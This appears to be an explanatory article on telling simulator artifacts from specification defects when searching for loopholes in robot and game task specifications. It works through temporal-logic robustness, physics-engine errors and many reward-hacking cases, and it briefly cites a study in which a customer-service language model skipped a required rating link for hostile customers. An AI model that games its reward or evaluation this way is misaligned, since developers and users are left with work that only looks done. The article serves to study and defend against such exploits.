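# Simulator artifacts in adversarial testing of task specifications

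## How a task specification is tested in a simulator

A task specification is a formal statement of what counts as doing a task. It can be a formula in a temporal logic (a notation for what has to be true at which times) or a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of a machine's behavior for a learning program to maximize. A specification can differ from its author's intent, which includes whatever the author wanted but didn't write down. Adversarial testing looks for these differences by having a program search for behavior that satisfies the specification but that its author would still reject.

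These searches mostly run in simulators because they need a great many trials, some of which would break a real machine. According to *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), learning a control policy (a rule that turns what a robot senses into motor commands) takes billions of calls to a simulator. But a simulator only approximates the world, so the search may return behavior that works only because of a simulator error, and it will never return a loophole that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

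People are poor at checking a task specification by reading its formula, even carefully. The user studies in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found errors in how people read and write linear temporal logic, a standard language for stating what software must do. *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023) reports human experiments in which temporal-logic specifications were not inherently interpretable and experts in formal methods overestimated how interpretable they were. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes faulty formulas written by users with a working knowledge of the logic, including a tautology, a formula that every possible behavior satisfies. Software can catch a tautology from the formula alone, but other faults show up only when someone checks the formula against what the system does.

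### A walking robot and its score

Suppose an engineer wants a walking robot to get 5 m ahead within 10 s without falling over. Write x for its distance ahead of the starting point and h for the height of its torso, both in meters. In signal temporal logic, which builds formulas out of inequalities on measured signals, the task becomes:

F[0,10](x ≥ 5) ∧ G[0,10](h ≥ 0.3)

F stands for "eventually", G stands for "globally", and the brackets give the time window in seconds. The formula requires the robot to be at least 5 m ahead of its starting point at some moment in the first 10 seconds, and to keep its torso at least 0.3 m off the ground throughout those 10 seconds. The robot may reach the 5 m mark at second six and then go back. The formula does not restrict its gait or what it does to its surroundings.

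A formula like this is either true or false of a trajectory, which gives a search little to go on. A robot that got 4.9 m and a robot that never moved would both simply fail. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size is the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules. An inequality scores the amount by which it holds. "Eventually" takes the largest score in its window, "globally" takes the smallest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two sides. For the robot this gives:

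robustness = min( max(x − 5), min(h − 0.3) )

with the inner maximum and minimum running over the 10 seconds. Here is one trajectory, sampled every two seconds to keep the arithmetic short:

| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (m) | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| h (m) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| x − 5 | −5.0 | −4.1 | −2.9 | −1.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
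| h − 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The largest value of x − 5 is 0.6 and the smallest value of h − 0.3 is 0.08. The robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.08, so the robot satisfies the formula with 8 cm to spare at its lowest dip. If it had stumbled to 0.25 m at second four, the robustness would be −0.05 no matter how far past 5 m it went. If it had covered 9 m with its original lowest dip, the robustness would still be 0.08.

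### The search loop

The search begins by proposing behaviors, each encoded as a list of numbers, such as the joint angles at evenly spaced moments or the weights of a neural network that drives the legs. The simulator runs each behavior and returns a trajectory, and a monitor computes its robustness. The search then varies the best candidates to produce the next batch. The nested minimums and maximums make robustness a kinked and bumpy function of those numbers, so most tools use methods that need only each candidate's score, not the function's slope.

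Keeping the best candidate assumes that the simulator ranks the candidates correctly, which is a stronger requirement than predicting each one's performance roughly. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the simulator's predictions were roughly right but its ranking was wrong. Their specification rewarded only the distance a small four-legged robot moved in a set direction at each step. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten that spanned a range of simulated speeds, and ran those on the physical robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the one that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot.

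Someone still has to judge whether a high-scoring behavior is a cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of language models, defines an action as gaming the specification if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. This definition also fits robots fairly well. Robustness determines whether the behavior scores highly, but a person watching the recording, or a rule, has to determine whether it was intended. The language-model study used a rule in one of its tests, where a customer-service model had to send every customer a link for rating its performance. The study measured gaming by how much more often the model left out the link for a hostile customer than for a friendly one. For the robot, a rule might flag any contact with the furniture. Such a rule states part of the intent that was not written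 down earlier, and it catches only what its writer thought of.

A behavior that satisfies the specification in the simulator and violates the intent is a finding.

### One step of a physics engine

Whether to believe a finding depends a good deal on the physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, contact and friction in small time steps. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which introduces a new engine, describes the usual step as collision detection, then contact resolution, then time integration. The engine also has to add up the forces that have nothing to do with contact. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of an engine that robotics researchers use widely, gives the equation that ties the pieces together:

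M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

M contains the masses and inertias of the robot's parts, and a contains the accelerations of its joints. The term c covers gravity and the forces that come from rotation, τ covers the forces from motors and springs, and f covers the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. The engine solves for a and uses it to advance the robot's motion by a small time step. Every part of this calculation involves some approximation.

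**Collision detection** finds which bodies are touching and where. For this step, MuJoCo replaces each user-supplied mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would give it, but still draws the original. A table supplied as one mesh would therefore look normal but be solid between the legs. By default, MuJoCo also skips collisions between two parts that share a joint, so a shin can pass into a thigh unless the model's author sets joint limits that prevent it.

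The simulator's treatment of forces from gravity and rotation is close to textbook mechanics, but its motor model is cruder. According to the manual, a linear formula calculates each actuator's force from its command, position and speed, but some real actuators don't behave that way, especially those with built-in controllers.

**Contact resolution** computes how hard the ground pushes back, and according to *ComFree-Sim* it is where engines often differ most in realism. For rigid bodies, the ground can push a foot but never pull it, and the push ends once the foot lifts away. Friction cannot exceed the push multiplied by a friction coefficient, and when the foot slides, friction opposes the sliding at that limit. These rules are hard to solve together, so engines relax one or another of them. Le Lidec and colleagues examined these relaxations in each engine. Several popular engines replace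 the round cone of permitted contact forces with a four-sided pyramid, which biases friction toward the pyramid's corners and makes grip depend on direction. MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics engine, use a formulation that lets a sliding body and the ground push on each other across a small gap. The gap equals the time step times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed, which is 1.6 mm for a step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 0.8 and a foot sliding at 1 m/s.

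Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The MuJoCo manual argues that rigid contact is also an approximation, since every real material gives a little, and that soft contact is often more realistic. Le Lidec and colleagues reply, in effect, that the softness should then depend on the materials, whereas MuJoCo sets it to make the equations easier to solve. Other simulators model contact even more simply. *Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for soft robots, makes the contact force proportional to how deeply two bodies overlap, calculates it once before each step, and holds it constant during the step.

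**Integration** turns acceleration into motion. The simplest method adds acceleration times the time step to the velocity, then adds the new velocity times the time step to the position. The engine checks for contact only once per step. A foot coming down at 2 m/s moves 4 mm in a 2-millisecond step, so it can be nearly that deep in the floor before the engine detects contact. Shorter steps reduce the error but slow the simulation, which matters in a search that needs another simulation for every candidate.

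### Testing a specification and testing a system

Most published work on searching in simulators instead takes the requirement as correct and looks for circumstances in which a given system breaks it, which researchers call falsification. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) formulates the problem for traffic as a search for behavior by other road users that leads the car under test to violate a fixed specification, with the car's controller also fixed. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with the full software of a real self-driving car, turning right in front of a simulated pedestrian. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted, and scored each run against a temporal-logic safety property.

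A falsifier searches for inputs that lower robustness and stops when robustness falls below zero. In one benchmark that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use, a car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and the search sets seven throttle values and three brake values. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so the run is a counterexample. With full throttle at the first three settings and none after that, the speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and goes over 120 shortly afterward. That run is a near miss for a falsifier, but someone testing the specification would examine it, because if the author wanted the car to stay under 120 for the whole drive, the run satisfies the formula but not the author's intent.

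Specification testing therefore needs robustness to stay positive, and it lets the search vary the robot's own behavior. A falsifier can detect a violated requirement from negative robustness, but specification testing has no equivalent number for detecting a violated intent.

Simulator errors confound both kinds of test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70 m road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. At least one of those results must be wrong for any given real car on that road, and a tester who used only one simulator would not know whether theirs was. Most measurements of how often simulated results hold up come from similar work on driving systems with fixed requirements. They are relevant to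 specification testing by analogy, since a physics engine that models tire grip incorrectly can also model foot grip incorrectly, but the rates should not be applied to it directly.

### Two findings with the same score

In a hypothetical test, the walking robot is in a simulated room with a light table between it and the 5 m mark, and the search returns two findings.

In one of them, the robot goes around the table without taking a step. It vibrates its feet very fast and slides over the floor, ending 5.9 m ahead. Its torso stays nearly level and never drops below 0.41 m. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports similar behavior in the humanoid model that many researchers run in MuJoCo. When the model is rewarded for walking forward, its joints often oscillate at high frequency and its body glides forward, which the paper attributes to peculiarities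 of the simulator.

In the other finding, the robot walks straight into the table with an ordinary gait, knocks it over, and continues over the wreckage to 5.3 m. Its lowest torso height is also 0.41 m. The engineer would never have accepted this, but the table is not in the formula.

The sliding robot scores min(0.9, 0.11) and the robot that hits the table scores min(0.3, 0.11), so both score 0.11. A person watching the recordings would reject both behaviors, and would probably suspect that the contact model caused the sliding and the formula allowed the collision. Those suspicions could be wrong, because real feet can creep when they shake, and the simulated table may be far lighter than the one in the building. The robustness can't be used to check them, because it depends only on x and h, and neither includes how the feet interacted with the floor or what happened to the table.

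## What separates a simulator defect from a specification defect

The engineer with the two findings has to decide whether to repair the simulator or the formula. If the contact model causes the sliding, the simulator needs repair and the formula can stay as it is. If the formula permits the collision, the collision would occur even in a perfect simulator, and the formula needs another clause. Telling the two kinds of defect apart requires definitions that don't depend on how a recording looks.

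### Four sets of behaviors

A behavior here means a whole trajectory, which includes what the robot did and how its surroundings responded. Each trajectory either belongs or doesn't belong to each of these sets:

- S, the behaviors the simulator allows
- D, the behaviors the deployment environment allows, meaning the place where the machine will actually work
- Φ, the behaviors that satisfy the specification
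- I, the behaviors that meet the intent

A finding is in S and in Φ but outside I. Whether it is also in D determines what the engineer has learned.

| | In S | In D | In Φ | In I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification defect that the search exposes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Simulation artifact | yes | no | yes | no |
| Missed loophole | no | yes | yes | no |

A specification is defective if any behavior lies in D and Φ but outside I. The search can expose the defect only through behaviors that also lie in S. For example, if the real building has a cleaning trolley and the simulated room doesn't, the robot could satisfy the formula in the real building by riding the trolley, but no search in the simulator would find that behavior.

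A simulator defect is any difference between S and D. Most of these differences never produce a finding. For example, a robot may walk well in simulation and trip on the real floor. This shows that the simulator is wrong, but it produces no finding because the simulated walk satisfied both the formula and the engineer.

If trajectories are compared exactly, S and D hardly overlap, because no simulated trajectory matches a real one to the last decimal. The engineer therefore has to describe a finding using only the details that matter to the formula and the intent, such as "shakes its feet and slides at least 5 m in 10 s". The same motor commands may also produce a different trajectory on the real robot. If the robot shakes its feet in the building but stays where it is, the slide is outside D even though the robot can execute the commands.

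A reward function ranks behaviors but doesn't divide them into passes and failures. The tester therefore has to choose a threshold, such as the score of the best honest solution so far, and treat any behavior that scores above it as satisfying the specification.

Under these definitions, a specification is defective only relative to a particular environment. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behavior, retells the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score also rewards hitting targets. Instead of finishing the course, a learning program circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent more than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues point out that the program would probably not have circled endlessly on a track without the lagoon. The same reward could have been harmless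 there.

### A search that designed solar panels

The definitions must also apply to objects that don't move. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a search for solar structures to put on a flat roof in Boston. A flat panel catches barely a third of the direct sunlight at seven on a midsummer morning, and panels at other angles can catch more. In the search, a large language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated a structure as a list of triangles. Each structure's score was the energy it would collect on one June day.

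A simulator calculated that energy. For every six minutes of daylight, it worked out the sun's position and traced a ray toward the sun from the center of each small patch of panel. If another panel blocked the ray, it treated the patch as shaded. The simulator then added up the light the patches absorbed, including light that had bounced once off another panel.

The first search returned designs about four times as efficient as the flat one, but they had panels floating in mid-air, some about 10 m up. At some angles, light could pass underneath the floating panels and reach others. A coding agent that Brenner and colleagues used to examine the designs identified the exploit and proposed a change to the scoring function. The new check starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with one it has already reached, and counts the triangles reached.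 If the count is lower than the total, some panels are floating, and the function penalizes the design heavily.

Unsupported panels can't float above a real roof, so the design lies outside D. The simulator allowed it because it models light but not gravity. That omission is a simulator defect, and the floating design is a simulation artifact.

The original specification didn't need to require support, even if the light calculation was right, because gravity would stop a builder from exploiting the omission. The builder might put the panels on thin posts and lose little light, but that is a different design, and the client might be happy with it. The check for shared corners would reject that design unless the posts were made of panels. It would also accept a heavy panel attached by a single corner, so it is only a rough substitute for the missing physics.

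With floating panels penalized, the search found high scores again by using slivers less than a millimeter across and panels stacked on top of each other. The ray tracer failed to register surfaces that small and that close together. Rays went through solid panels, which cast no shadow, and the stacked panels collected the same light several times. Brenner and colleagues then penalized overlap.

This time the objects could exist, since solar panels can be stacked. But on a real roof, the top panel would shade the ones beneath it and most of the extra energy would disappear. Light could not travel as it did in the simulator, so the behavior as a whole is outside D and the simulator was at fault. The specification's goal was more energy, as intended, and it needed no clause about overlap because real shadows already remove most of the gain.

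The search also moved structures outside the permitted box to avoid shadows, and Brenner and colleagues responded by enforcing the box's limits. This fault is harder to classify because the paper's brief description fits two explanations. If the ray tracer missed shadows outside the box, the simulator was wrong. But if the panels had spread out far enough not to shade each other, the same layout would work with real panels, and only a limit on the space they may occupy, which belongs in the specification, would rule it out.

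After the repairs, the best design with five times the flat panel's area collected 2.3 times as much energy as the panel and 2.9 percent more than a human-designed open cube of the same area. These figures come from the repaired simulator, so they are reliable only if the search did not exploit any remaining errors.

### Why the repair doesn't identify the fault

The fact that a new clause in the specification could block a finding does not show that the specification was at fault, because an author can always add a clause that excludes exactly that behavior. In the solar search, changes to the score blocked both the floating panels and the slivers, although the simulator was at fault in both cases.

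Asking whether a change to the simulator could block the finding doesn't separate the two kinds of defect either. If the engineer bolted the simulated table to the floor, the search would stop knocking it over, but the real table would still fall.

Published collections of such cases still often classify them by how they were repaired. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but they call the distinction fuzzy because the two jointly specify a task. One of their cases comes from the combat game StarCraft II, where learning programs were supposed to control small armies. The programs learned to leave the area where they had control, and the game's built-in opponent software then took over their units and fought well. The researchers changed how the area's boundary worked, so Dharna and colleagues list the case under environments. They add that they would have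 listed the same behavior under rewards if the researchers had penalized the programs instead.

Other repairs don't fit neatly under either heading. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek on an endless floor, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the floor and also penalized leaving it. At an experimental fusion reactor, a learned controller kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. This was a specification defect regardless of what the team changed to fix it, because the behavior had already worked on the real reactor.

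*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), an older collection, has a similar problem. It distinguishes "misspecified fitness functions" (a fitness function is the score in an evolutionary search) from "unintended debugging", where a search exploits a bug, but it puts two different kinds of case under the first heading. In one, a search designed an optical system that beat earlier solutions by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 m thick. In the other, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched their energy model, the search produced a solution that violated another physical law.

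A 20 m lens is absurd, but light would still pass through it as the formulas predict, so the fault lies in a specification that was too loose. Real carbon atoms can't sit on top of each other, so the result in which they do is a simulation artifact. Because the energy model served as both the simulator and the score, finding the faulty code wouldn't show which kind of defect this was, but comparing the result with real carbon does.

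A better question is therefore whether the machine could still produce the behavior and satisfy the specification if the deployment environment replaced the simulator while the specification and the intent stayed the same. Finding the answer can take further simulators or trials on the real machine, but the answer isn't always yes, so it can help distinguish the two kinds of defect.

Changing the specification to work around a simulator defect causes problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against training a program "to compensate for a broken simulator". One of the bugs it lists is a network simulator that calculates throughput from the data offered for sending instead of the data delivered. A program could earn a high reward by offering traffic that never arrives. A clause in the specification that caps offered traffic would hide the bug, and it might also limit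 the real network, where the operator can count what arrives.

### The argument that simulator bugs are specification failures

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, argue against treating simulator bugs as a separate and less interesting problem. Their argument has these steps:

1. A task specification, in a broad sense, includes the training environment as well as the reward.
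2. Its designer relies on assumptions about the environment. Many are never explicit, because they concern "details that simply never occurred to the designer".
3. When a program exploits a simulator bug, one of those assumptions was false. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
4. Designers make false assumptions about the real world too. Someone who builds a system to optimize traffic might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever program could find one.

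They conclude that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" and that simulator exploits are relevant to the real world even though it has no simulator bugs.

The first step depends on how "specification" is defined. If the specification includes the simulator, an error in the simulator is by definition an error in the specification. Someone who uses "specification" for the formula or reward alone can reject this step and still accept the others, which are factual claims and seem right.

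The fourth step has a real, small-scale precedent in which the bug was in the deployment environment itself. Lehman and colleagues describe that environment, a 1997 tournament in a university class where programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to open with a move enormously far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

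So the same sort of mistake lies behind both kinds of defect, and a search that exploits bugs in a simulator may exploit bugs elsewhere. But it doesn't follow that a particular simulator exploit will work in deployment. The traffic system's exploit would work on real roads because the faulty software is used there, whereas the robot that slides on hooked legs depends on physics that may exist only in its simulator. Even if an engineer calls both specification failures, they still have to find out whether the real robot will slide.

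The broad usage also needs to be divided. In the comments on *Specification gaming*, a reader asked why anyone who had faithfully captured the human concept of a task would need to worry about anything else. Krakovna replied that even a reward function that captures the concept perfectly has to be implemented on correct assumptions about the environment. She treated capturing the concept as a matter of design and getting the assumptions right as a matter of implementation. Her distinction differs from the one between S and D. A false belief about the simulator's friction and a false belief about real routing software are both implementation errors under her distinction, but only the second creates a loophole in deployment.

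### When the simulator is where the program will be used

Suppose a program learns to play an Atari game in an emulator, software that imitates the console, and will never be run anywhere else. S and D are then the same set, so every finding is a specification defect rather than a simulation artifact, even if it clearly comes from a programming mistake.

*Back to Basics* (2018) reports that an evolutionary search found a bug in *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player hops between cubes to change their colors. After the program finishes the first level in a certain way, the game doesn't advance, the platforms blink, and the score rises rapidly. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The trick was unreliable, since the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs from different starting conditions.

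For a program that will only play this version, those points count like any others. But the original arcade machine may not have the bug. In the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade machine, said the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" but that he didn't know the later version's code. If the arcade machine doesn't have the bug, the behavior is a simulation artifact for a program meant to play on that machine.

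*Montezuma's Revenge*, another Atari game, has faults of both kinds. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search that found a little-known bug in the game, the "treasure room curse". In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the top-scoring trajectory used it. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports a different bug in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software through which many learning programs play Atari games. This bug stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level, a restriction the original game doesn't have. For a program that will play the original, the treasure room is a way to exploit the specification, and the last-life restriction is a simulator defect. The restriction is just one of the rules if the program will stay in the Arcade Learning Environment.

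Whether a bug counts as a finding also depends on what the researchers wanted. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) describes a program that took a new route because a key reappeared after a while, and treats this as a feature of the game that the researchers hadn't known about. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a player who jumps from a certain rope onto a certain platform while carrying a key loses the key and collects a reward. Since the key comes back, the player can repeat this forever and never leave the level. The paper calls this a bug and gives a rule for detecting it. The key reappears in both studies, but only the second treats the result as a problem. Krakovna and colleagues note that someone who uses Atari games only to compare learning algorithms may not care how a program gets its points. For that person, the endless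 loop may not violate the intent.

The type of defect also doesn't determine how to repair it. During the development of *NERO*, a video game in which players train robots, the robots learned to walk straight up walls by wiggling, which exploited a bug in the game engine. Players would have had the same engine, so the wiggle counts as a specification defect. The developers still fixed the engine, which was sensible because they controlled the environment where the robots would be used. Developers of a physical walking robot can't do the same, because they can't change the friction of every floor it will walk on.

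### Findings with two causes

Some findings depend on both a simulator defect and a specification defect. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that OpenAI trained to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The program learned to collect these useless items and so failed to make the real ones it needed for better tools.

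Either removing the glitch or rewarding only crafted items would have stopped the program from collecting phantom items, so it makes little sense to argue over which fault was the true cause. The specification is defective if the program will be deployed in the version with the glitch, because it can keep collecting phantom items there. If the deployed version doesn't have the glitch, the same finding is an artifact of the simulator.

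The walking robot's collision may also have two causes. The formula has no term for the table, and the simulated table may be too light. Suppose the real table is somewhat heavier, and the robot still knocks it over but ends at 5.05 m instead of the simulated 5.3 m. With the torso as high as before, robustness falls from 0.11 to 0.05. Because robustness remains positive, a collision in the real building would still satisfy the formula, and the simulator error would only have exaggerated the margin.

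Now suppose the real table is so heavy that the robot stops against it at 3.1 m. Robustness is then −1.9, and the collision in the recording is a simulation artifact. If the engineer corrects the table's weight, the finding disappears, but the formula still has no term for furniture. A folding chair or a wastepaper basket in the same building might still give way. Before dismissing the finding, the engineer should add the building's lighter objects to the simulator and run the search again.

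## Exploits of numerical and contact errors

The walking robot slid past the table by shaking its feet very fast, and physics engines calculate fast motion least accurately. The engine treats forces as constant, or nearly so, within each time step, which causes little error while everything moves slowly. When a body moves fast or hits something hard, the engine may add energy that has no physical source or let the body pass through a wall. A search that keeps its best-scoring candidates will then keep the ones that benefit from the error.

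### Energy from the integrator

Suppose a weight on a spring is at distance x from its resting position and moves with velocity v. The spring accelerates it by −ω²x, where ω sets how fast it oscillates, in radians per second. For each kilogram of weight, the energy is

E = ½(v² + ω²x²)

Without friction, a real weight would keep this energy. Explicit Euler, one of the simplest integration methods, takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a time step of length h and applies them to the whole step:

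x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

Squaring the new values and adding them gives

v′² + ω²x′² = (v² − 2hω²xv + h²ω⁴x²) + (ω²x² + 2hω²xv + h²ω²v²)

The two terms that contain xv cancel. The rest is (1 + h²ω²)(v² + ω²x²), so

E′ = (1 + (hω)²) · E

Every explicit Euler step multiplies the energy by the same factor, wherever the weight is in its swing. On a graph of v against ωx, the true motion follows a circle, but each step moves along a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

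With a time step of 0.01 s, one second takes 100 steps:

| ω (rad/s) | Energy gained per step | Energy after 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.01 times the original |
| 10 | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 30 | 9% | about 5,500 times |

An engineer who tests the simulator with slow movements will see an error of about 1 percent and may reasonably accept it. But a small robot leg can reach ω = 30, which is fewer than five oscillations a second. The energy after t seconds is roughly e^(hω²t) times the original, where h is the time step, so doubling the frequency quadruples the exponent. Halving the time step halves the exponent, so rerunning a finding with a shorter step is a useful test.

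Drag damps the oscillation, but the integrator can add energy faster than drag removes it. If drag alone would remove energy at a rate c per second, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − ch + (hω)², so the oscillation grows whenever hω² is larger than c. At ω = 10, the error cancels drag that would otherwise halve the energy every 0.7 s, while at ω = 1 it cancels only drag so weak that halving the energy would take more than a minute.

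In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. One of his aims was fast swimming. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated integration errors gave them enough free energy to swim at unrealistic speeds.

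Small parts suit this exploit because the same muscle can shake a light part faster than a heavy one. Lehman and colleagues don't give the time step or the twitching frequency, so the spring calculation explains the kind of error but can't reproduce its size. After Sims repaired the simulator, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The version he published used a more accurate integrator, which estimated its error at each step and shortened the step when necessary.

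The method described earlier, which moves the body at its new velocity instead of its old one, also stops this energy growth. It is a much smaller change and takes no more computation than explicit Euler. For a spring with hω = 0.1, the energy oscillates within about 5 percent of a constant value. But the method becomes unstable once hω reaches 2, and a simulated floor can easily be stiff enough to reach that limit.

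### Missed and late collisions

A body moving at 20 m/s covers 0.2 m in a time step of 0.01 s. Suppose it is heading for a wall 0.1 m thick, and the engine checks for contact once per step. If the body is 5 cm in front of the wall at one check, it is 5 cm behind the wall at the next. The engine never detects an overlap, so it never applies a force. Engineers call this tunneling. In the solar-panel search, the ray tracer similarly missed slivers less than a millimeter across.

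Whether a body tunnels depends on where it is when the engine checks for contact. A point-sized body would get through this wall from half of all starting positions, because the checks are 20 cm apart and the wall is 10 cm thick. A ball 5 cm wide would get through from a quarter of them, and a ball more than 10 cm wide could not get through. A search can usually shift a run-up by a few centimeters, so it may find a way through a wall that stops the body in half of all trials. Some engines prevent tunneling by checking the body's whole path during each step, which takes more computation.

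More often the engine detects the collision late, when one body is already inside the other, and then has to push them apart. The simplest way, which *Evolution Gym* uses, is to treat the surface as a stiff spring and hold its force constant during each step.

Suppose a floor of this kind pushes back with 40,000 newtons per meter of overlap, and a 1 kg foot lands on it at 2 m/s. Gravity is small enough to ignore.

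1. At one check the foot is just touching the floor. There is no overlap, so there is no force.
2. One step of 0.01 s later, the foot is 2 cm deep and still moving at 2 m/s.
3. The floor now pushes with 800 newtons for a whole step. This changes the foot's velocity by 8 m/s, so the foot leaves the floor at 6 m/s.

The foot arrived with 2 joules of kinetic energy and left with 18, enough to throw it about 1.8 m into the air. A real floor would have slowed the foot from the moment of contact and returned at most the 2 joules. In the simulation, the foot sank 2 cm into the floor without resistance, and the spring then released energy it had never stored. This happened even though the example uses the integration method that doesn't leak energy at low frequencies. The floor's stiffness and the foot's low mass give an hω of exactly 2 in this example.

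The result again depends on timing. If the foot had been 1 cm above the floor at the last check before contact, it would have been only 1 cm deep at the next one and left at 2 m/s, the same speed it arrived at. A search can adjust a gait until the feet land at moments when the error adds speed.

Other engines replace the stiff spring with a solver that computes the forces needed to stop two bodies from moving further into each other. They add a correction called Baumgarte stabilization, which makes the bodies separate at a speed proportional to the overlap. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* describes a re-implementation of Sims's system that replaces his springs with an engine of this type. The correction can also add energy. If it is set to remove a fifth of the overlap per step and each step is 0.01 s, a foot 2 cm below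 the floor's surface gets an upward speed of 0.4 m/s, which it may keep after it has cleared the floor.

The engine must also choose which way to push. The shortest way out of the overlap is usually right, but for a body more than halfway into a thin wall, the shortest way out is on the far side. Corners also cause problems, because several directions lead out of the overlap and the shortest can change abruptly between steps.

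### Creatures that jumped, vibrated and flew

Sims also tried to evolve jumping. Some of his creatures struck the corners of two of their body parts together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare them to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Two parts of the same body push on each other equally and in opposite directions, so a blow between them can't by itself lift the body's center of mass. A real creature has to push on the ground to jump, and its muscles have to supply the energy. Sims corrected this error as well.

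A later project by Nick Cheney and others evolved the bodies of soft robots, each made of cells, for locomotion. To save computation, the simulator set each robot's time step according to its estimated stability. Robots with more cells were presumed less stable and got shorter time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between collision checks, the simulator pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

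Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how the time step was calculated so that cells would sink less. Only the last change deals directly with the cause. The minimum size also rules out small robots that would have moved without exploiting the simulator, and the extra damping may make the ground less realistic for robots that never exploited it. Making all three changes was sensible if the aim was to continue evolving robots, but a tester who wanted to know which error had produced the vibration would have needed to make them one at a time.

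The walking robot also drifts forward on vibrating feet, as in this case, so the engineer has reason to check how deep the feet sink and how the floor pushes them out. But the robot's simulator may have a different error, or none that matters here.

University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from an evolutionary computation laboratory, describes a case that is easier to judge, a flying robot. A supervisor gave a student who was learning to evolve soft robots a simple task with a standard genetic algorithm, a search that copies the best candidates and varies the copies. The student sent back a graph of the best score in each generation. The score started low, rose and leveled off, as it should when such a search is working.

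The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The video showed the robot flying away because it had exploited a bug in the physics simulation. University of Tsukuba does not identify the bug or describe any fix. A force that pushes overlapping bodies apart could launch a robot like this, but so could other errors. The video was enough to reject the result because such a robot obviously can't fly. The post warns that the same thing could happen in problems that are harder to visualize.

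### Exploits in a game of hide-and-seek

The cases so far come from evolutionary search. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to earn more reward, leads to the same sort of behavior. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used MuJoCo to train the hide-and-seek players mentioned earlier. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. A player that went too far outside an 18 m square lost 10 points. Players could grab, move and lock boxes and ramps in place, but the reward did not depend on what they did with them.

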